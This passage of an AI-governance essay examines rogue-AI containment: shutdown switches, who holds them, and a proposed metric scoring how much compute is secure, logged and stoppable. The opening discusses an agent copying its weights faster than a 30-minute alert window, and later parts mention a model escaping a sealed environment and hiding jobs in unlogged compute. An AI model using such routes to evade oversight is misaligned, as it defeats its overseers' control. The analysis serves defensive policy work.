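An agent can move faster if it doesn't have to take its model with it. The program that directs the agent may be small enough to copy in seconds, but it can't work without a model. If it uses a model through a developer's online service, the developer can stop it by blocking its account, wherever the program is. An agent that takes its own model has to copy a far larger file and find suitable chips at the destination. At 10 gigabits per second, a 2-terabyte file would take 27 minutes to copy, slightly less than OpenAI's 30-minute limit for dismissing an alert. At a site with a fast, uncapped connection,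 that limit alone would be too slow.

Once copies of a rogue AI have spread around the world, the remaining options are drastic. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers a nuclear-scale electromagnetic pulse high in the atmosphere, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialized AI designed to fight the rogue system. It finds that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably. A shutdown system is most useful while the model is still confined to a few known sites, which is a good reason to fund earlier detection.

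### Power over everyone who depends on the compute

A reliable off switch would give its holder power over everyone who needs the compute. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute, so their cloud providers could already stop much of their business. A government that controlled licenses for AI chips could threaten foreign buyers during a trade dispute, or its own critics at home. Governments would be vulnerable too. If a ministry of defense relied on licensed chips, the licensing authority could pressure it by delaying a renewal.

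The switch would also attract thieves and saboteurs. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opposes the AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill that would require companies to build such switches into their AI systems. It argues that the switch would cause the disaster it is meant to prevent. That claim is too general, because a local switch that only works by hand would be hard to abuse on a large scale, but it is a much better argument against one remote switch for all the world's chips. Sahoo and Shenk similarly warn that the features that make compute governable also make control over it worth acquiring.

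Barnett and colleagues accept that their measures would greatly expand governments' authority over AI, but argue that limited oversight now could avoid far more invasive measures after dangerous systems have spread. This is a reasonable answer to concerns about heavy regulation, but it doesn't address the risk that a government misuses its power to shut down compute.

Splitting the authority would help more. Sahoo and Shenk recommend separation of duties, so that an agent can't both create the conditions for an action and carry it out. The same principle could apply to people. For example, five officials from different institutions could hold keys, with any three able to order a stop. If each independently has a 5 percent chance of wrongly approving a stop, the chance of a wrongful stop is about 0.1 percent. If each also has a 10 percent chance of being unreachable, a justified stop would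 fail about 0.9 percent of the time. Both risks are much lower than with a single official, but they would be higher if one president or company could pressure several keyholders at once.

Petrie and colleagues want their hardware design to be open to public inspection, which would also help. Narrower shutdown orders would limit the damage from misuse, since an official has less leverage when halting one named workload than when closing a whole data center.

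Court review already provides a check, but it causes delay. As a compromise, officials could order a short halt immediately, which would lapse unless a judge confirmed it. Someone other than those officials would have to enforce the deadline, because in Sahoo and Shenk's model, one agent could keep extending emergency powers after the emergency had ended. With an enforced limit of, say, 72 hours, the hospital's investigators could have had the agent stopped after about four days instead of six, and the firm could still have made its case in court.

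## Combining the evidence into one figure

A single figure for how much AI compute is secure, monitored and able to be shut down has to combine four facts about each site: its capacity, its security level, the share of its work that auditors can check in the logs, and the time it takes to shut down. The formula below is only an illustration, and is about the simplest way to combine them.

- S(L, T) = sum of (capacity × logged share) over all sites with a security level of at least L and a time to stop of at most T

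S is containment capacity in H100-equivalents, and dividing it by total capacity gives a percentage. Security and time to stop are pass-or-fail conditions, so a site that fails either adds nothing to S. The logged share is a fraction because a site can log only part of its work.

### One fleet, three scores

Suppose a developer uses a million H100-equivalents at four sites, A to D. Outsiders have assessed the security of A and D, checked their logs and timed a full shutdown at each. The only evidence for B and C is their operators' statements.

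| Site | Capacity | Security level | Logged share | Time to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400,000 | SL3, assessed | 100% | 10 minutes, tested |
| B (rented) | 300,000 | SL3, claimed | 80% | 2 hours, untested |
| C (abroad) | 200,000 | SL2 | 50% | unknown |
| D | 100,000 | SL4, assessed | 100% | 10 minutes, tested |

The score depends on the cut-offs and on what counts as evidence.

| Standard | Sites that count | Score |
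|---|---|---|
| SL3, one hour, proven evidence only | A and D | 50% |
| SL3, one day, claims accepted | A, D and 80% of B | 74% |
| SL4, one hour | D | 10% |

All three scores are correct, though the developer would presumably quote 74 percent and its critics 10 percent. The difference between 50 and 74 percent comes entirely from B, which counts only if the standard both allows a full day and accepts unproven claims. B is too slow for a one-hour limit even if its claims are true, and nobody has tested it.

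Ideally, the cut-off for security would depend on who is likely to want the model, and the cut-off for stopping time on how quickly the weights could be copied out. B takes two hours to stop, which would be too slow if a 2-terabyte model could be copied out in 27 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second link, but fast enough if the link were a tenth as fast. A rule could compare each site's stopping time with its own copying time, but inspectors would then have to measure every outgoing link and repeat the calculation whenever a link or the model changed.

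A regulator would find it easier to fix one pair of cut-offs in advance and make companies also publish their scores for a few other pairs. That stops a company from choosing its cut-offs after seeing its results. However, the fixed pair will suit some sites badly and will need revising as attackers improve.

### Why separate percentages don't combine

If a company publishes three separate percentages and readers multiply them, the result can be well below the share of compute that meets all three conditions. In this fleet, if claims are accepted and the limit is one day, 80 percent of the compute is at SL3 or above, 84 percent is logged and 80 percent is stoppable. Multiplying these gives 54 percent, but 74 percent of the compute meets all three. With proven evidence only, each share is 50 percent and the product is 12.5 percent, but the true figure is 50 percent.

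Multiplying the three shares is accurate only if the properties are unrelated. Here the same two sites have all three, so multiplying gives too low a figure. Real fleets are probably similar, because a company that tests a site's security is likely to test its shutdown too. But multiplying can also give too high a figure. If A and D had proven security while only B and C had tested shutdowns, each share would be 50 percent and multiplying would give 25 percent, even though no compute would have both. Calculating the overlap therefore requires records for each site, not just the totals.

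Averages are no better. Weighted by capacity, the fleet's average security level is 2.9. A fleet with 95 percent of its compute at SL3 and 5 percent at SL1 would have the same average, although the SL1 sites could stop only amateurs. *Measurement Guide for Information Security* (Schroeder, Trinh and Pillitteri, 2024), a NIST publication, treats scales of this kind as rankings, not measurements. An average assumes equal steps between levels, but nobody has shown that the step from SL1 to SL2 is as large as the step from SL4 to SL5. A median is valid for a ranking, and the median chip here is at SL3, but readers can't learn anything about C from that.

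The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) covers additive, geometric and non-compensatory ways of combining indicators. The choice matters a lot when one score is very low. Suppose a site scores 100 for monitoring, 100 for shutdown and 10 for security. Its additive average is 70 and its geometric mean is 46, while a non-compensatory rule, under which no other score can make up for bad security, would fail it. Failing the site seems right for containment, because good logs can't undo the theft of a model.

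The formula is more lenient about logging, which is debatable. It gives B credit for the 80 percent of its work that is logged, even though the other 20 percent runs in the same building and someone who wanted to hide a job there would use the unlogged part.

The nearest published relative of this formula comes from bank regulation. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, adapts the idea of risk-weighted assets, which regulators use to decide how much capital a bank must hold. For a model that a company uses internally, the proposed measure is:

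- effective compute-at-risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach are scores from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely deployed systems in the industry. In Mehta's example, a model trained with 3×10^26 FLOP scores 0.70 for autonomy and 0.15 for reach, which gives about 3.2×10^25 "weighted FLOP". A model trained with a tenth as much compute could get nearly the same result if it scored 1 on both factors. The two models would need quite different precautions, but the result wouldn't show which one a company had.

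Multiplying the factors also gives a result near zero whenever one factor is near zero. A very capable model in a sealed test environment has almost no reach, so it would appear almost harmless. Mehta therefore sets a minimum reach score for capable models, and would recalculate the result whenever a model's reach changed. OpenAI's models escaped from such an environment in July, so the minimum is needed. S has a similar flaw, because a site that misses the time limit by one minute adds as little as a site that nobody can stop.

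### One copy at the weakest site

S measures hardware, so it doesn't reflect Jang's point that a model is only as safe as its least protected copy. If the developer puts its newest model on all four sites, the copy at C limits the model to SL2 protection, whatever the fleet's total score. Deleting that copy would make the model harder to steal, but the proven score would stay at 50 percent. Doubling the size of A would raise the score to 64 percent without improving the model's protection against theft.

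For a particular model, the three properties have to be combined in different ways:

- security is the lowest level among the sites that hold a copy
- time to stop is the longest among the sites that can run it
- unmonitored compute is the sum across all the sites

For the developer's newest model, this gives SL2, an unknown time to stop, and 160,000 unlogged H100-equivalents. At 40 percent of its 16-bit peak speed, this unlogged hardware could perform about 5×10^26 operations in 90 days, roughly the number Epoch AI estimates was used to train Grok 4.

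The remedy is to calculate the figure separately for each important model and set it to zero if any copy is at a site below the standard. The SL3 figure for the newest model would then be zero. It would rise to 500,000 only if the developer removed the copies from both B and C, because nobody has confirmed B's security.

This would halve the developer's capacity for running that model and require it to track every backup and checkpoint. The figure would also be unstable, since one employee copying one file to C could reduce it from 500,000 to zero. But that drop would accurately reflect the model's loss of protection.

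### Claims, tests and expiry dates

When some evidence is missing, the safest rule is to count unproven compute as zero. Mehta similarly scores each model at the pessimistic end of its range. The model in the example scores 3.2×10^25 on the best estimate but 6.4×10^25 on the pessimistic one, because its developer disclosed only part of what it can do. The strictest controls start at 5×10^25, so the incomplete disclosure makes the model subject to them. The thresholds are illustrative, but scoring this way gives developers a good incentive to disclose more.

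Under this rule, our developer could raise its one-day score from 50 to 74 percent without building anything, by having outsiders confirm what B's operator says. But the rule underrates sites that can't prove how good they are. A site that handles government secrets, for example, might be very secure but unable to admit testers.

A range of 50 to 74 percent is a clearer one-day score than the 62 percent that comes from counting claims at half value. The single figure would be hard to interpret, because B either meets SL3 or it doesn't.

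Inspectors don't need to test everything, at least for the logs. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) estimates how many chips out of 2.5 billion they would have to examine each year for a 90 percent chance of detecting a serious violation. The number is 580,000 if a violation needed 10,000 chips, and 58,000 if it needed 100,000. For comparison, the paper estimates that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons, examines roughly 140,000 items a year.

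The sample size is approximately:

- chips to examine = 2.3 × total chips ÷ chips involved in the violation

In a fleet of a million chips, inspectors would need to examine about 230 to have a 90 percent chance of catching a violation involving 10,000 chips. For a violation involving 100 chips, they would need to examine about 23,000. Both numbers are minimums, since they hold only if every chip is on the inspectors' list and examining a misused chip always reveals the misuse.

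Proof also goes out of date as attackers improve. If A's rating expired before the next test, the proven SL3 score would immediately fall from 50 to 10 percent, even if nothing at the site had changed. Staggering the tests would avoid some of these drops. A regulator could also combine regular retesting with an emergency trigger, as Mehta suggests for AI safety requirements generally. The release of a much better hacking model, for example, could require new tests immediately. Either way, companies would pay for tests indefinitely.

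### Rented and shared chips

The developer rents B, so the chips' owner may include them in its own figures. If both companies publish totals that include B, anyone who adds them will count its 300,000 H100-equivalents twice. Each company also has only part of the evidence, so neither can work out B's contribution to S without the other's help.

The obvious fix is to give each chip an identifier and count it once, at the building where it is installed. The owner would report on security and shutdown, the tenant would report on workloads, and an auditor would combine the two reports. Both companies would have to let the auditor see information that their contracts may keep private. Chips that several tenants share would also need hourly records.

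Renting compute also makes it easier to evade a cut-off. Ansari describes a RAND model in which a training run of 5.8×10^23 FLOP, the amount used for the open model BLOOM, is split into 58 parts of 10^22 FLOP each. If every part ran at a different provider, each provider would see only a small job. Providers could detect the full run only by sharing information about their customers, which they have commercial and legal reasons to avoid. The United Nations brief adds that a developer can get around checks based on a chip's location by renting capacity in another jurisdiction. The total would therefore need to include sites like C wherever they are, even if the regulator has no power to inspect them.

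### Small clusters that matter

Because S weights each site by capacity, small sites barely affect it. A cluster of about 25 H100s, 0.0025 percent of this fleet, could hold a 2-terabyte model in memory. Leaving that cluster out wouldn't change any published score, but a thief who broke into it could take the whole model.

*Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, points out that an algorithmic secret can be a couple of lines of code. That would fit on a laptop, which a count of AI compute would not include.

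Lowering the minimum site size would help only if someone could find the smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can still detect most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is hiding them, but detection gets much worse below that size. A site of 100 fits in a 12-meter shipping container. The 10,000 threshold may itself be optimistic, because it rests on a single analysis of satellite images and on the assumption that sites have distinctive water-cooling equipment. Even Colossus 2 has used air-cooled chillers.

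Yet some proposed international agreements would start monitoring or licensing at much smaller sizes. The lowest cut-offs that Koopmanschap and Barten list are 16 H100s, 10^17 FLOP per second (about 100 H100s at their 16-bit peak) and 10^18 FLOP per second (about 1,000). Inspectors would therefore depend on owners to declare most of these sites, and the agreement would cover only declared compute if hidden sites can't be found.

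A better approach is to keep the capacity total for large sites and add a separate list of critical places of any size, including every machine that stores weights or the keys to them. The list would be long and very valuable to an attacker.

### Raising the score without protecting anything

Our developer could most easily improve its score by transferring C to an affiliate, renting back the service, and leaving the site out of its total. The proven SL3 score would rise from 50 to 62.5 percent, and the looser score from 74 to 92.5 percent, although the same model would still be running on the same poorly protected machines. The developer could also save money by lowering D from SL4 to SL3, which would not change the SL3 score.

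As Dean and Larsen warn about compute disclosures, nobody has to lie for this to happen.

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how nuclear facilities report an itemized list of their material, which the IAEA compares with its own measurements to detect anything missing. An AI version would list the hardware in each data center. If a developer starts the year with a million chips, receives 150,000 and retires 30,000, inspectors should find 1.12 million at the end of the year. If they find 1.1 million, the developer has to explain where the other 20,000 went. A transfer to an affiliate would appear in the records, and the regulator could require the chips to stay in the total as long as they run the developer's models.

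Krawec thinks such inventories are not very feasible at present because no authority can demand them. The comparison with nuclear material also works better for chips than for models. Ansari points out that border detectors can find nuclear material because it is radioactive, but smuggled chips emit no such signal. Model weights are even harder to track, because a thief can copy them and leave the original where inspectors expect it.

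Regulators let large banks use their own models to calculate risk-weighted assets, and Mehta notes that banks chose assumptions that made the result look better. The international Basel rules now require a bank's own result to be at least 72.5 percent of the result from a standard method. Mehta wants AI companies to publish both their own score and a standardized one, let outside auditors check the inputs, and face penalties for serious misreporting.

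A higher containment capacity makes a company look better, so the rule would have to be reversed. Suppose the standard method gave 500,000 H100-equivalents. If that had to be at least 72.5 percent of the company's own figure, the company could report at most about 690,000, so our developer's 740,000 would be too high. The 72.5 percent threshold has no special significance for AI, and a standard method would sometimes be unfair to an unusual but well-protected site, but it would at least make the gap between the two figures visible.

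Mehta acknowledges that the comparison with banks has limits. A bank's balance sheet has to balance, but there is no equivalent check on an AI model's capabilities. Markets continually reassess a bank's risk and central banks can lend to it in a crisis, but nothing similar exists for a dangerous model that has escaped. Mehta accepts that critics could therefore accuse such a system of providing "false assurance", and answers that the scores should be tested in exercises before anybody relies on them. Counting chips is more reliable than scoring autonomy and reach, because chip accounts do have to balance. The security level is more like Mehta's scores, because it depends on expert judgment.

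### What a published figure gives away

Changes in the percentage can help an attacker, even if a single figure seems too vague to be useful. Suppose the developer publishes its scores every quarter, and the proven SL3 score falls from 50 to 10 percent. Readers who know the total can work out that 400,000 H100-equivalents have lost their rating. Epoch AI's public map gives estimated sizes for the largest sites, so an attacker could look for one that matches.

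The United Nations brief calls this problem the "transparency-security tradeoff" and notes that even a site's location or capacity can leak sensitive information. War on the Rocks goes further, arguing that under a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China, each additional measure of assurance may expose something strategically valuable. Attempts to hide it leave doubts that domestic opponents can use to demand more assurance. If that's right, no level of disclosure would satisfy everybody.

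There are several ways to publish less, each with its own cost:

- Delay publication until the company has fixed the weakness. Customers and the public would meanwhile rely on an old score.
- Combine several companies. At the end of 2025 the five leading developers had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, so the same failure would lower their joint score by less than 7 percentage points. But nobody could then compare the companies, which removes most of the incentive to improve.
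- Give the site records only to a confidential inspector, as countries do with their declarations to the IAEA. Krawec expects that companies would be more willing to take part on those terms. The public would have to trust the inspector.

Confidential computing might reduce the need for trust. The United Nations brief describes how a developer and an evaluator could agree on a program, each supply private data, and learn only the program's final result. The same approach could presumably calculate S from several companies' records without revealing any company's sites to the others. It would not show whether the records were true, and the brief warns that the technology may not be secure against every state.

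### One figure or a table

The alternative to a single figure is to report the three properties separately. For the invented fleet, with SL3 and one day as the cut-offs, the table would look like this:

| Property | Proven | Claimed only | Not met or unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure at SL3 or above | 500,000 | 300,000 | 200,000 |
| Logged | 500,000 | 340,000 | 160,000 |
| Stoppable within one day | 500,000 | 300,000 | 200,000 |

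This is much more useful than an overall score of 50 percent to someone who has to fix the problems, because it shows that 300,000 H100-equivalents need a security assessment and a shutdown test, and that 160,000 have no logs. Schroeder and colleagues likewise warn that one measure may not provide enough information for decisions about risk.

The OECD notes that composite indexes are easier to interpret than many separate indicators, although users often misread them because they can't see how the indexes were made. A minister or an investor is also more likely to remember one percentage than nine numbers.

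Unlike S, the table also doesn't show how many chips are secure, logged and stoppable at once. Each row has 500,000 in the "proven" column, but these may not be the same chips, so the overlap could be anything from zero to 500,000. Neither the table nor S shows that the newest model has a copy at C.

The most sensible format is therefore the table with two lines below it, one for the proven overlap (500,000) and one for the lowest security level at any site that holds the newest model (SL2). The date of the oldest test would also help. If a law needed a single condition for starting a training run, it could use S with proven evidence and fixed cut-offs. It would also need a rule about where the weights may go, because otherwise the developer could meet the condition and then copy the model to C.
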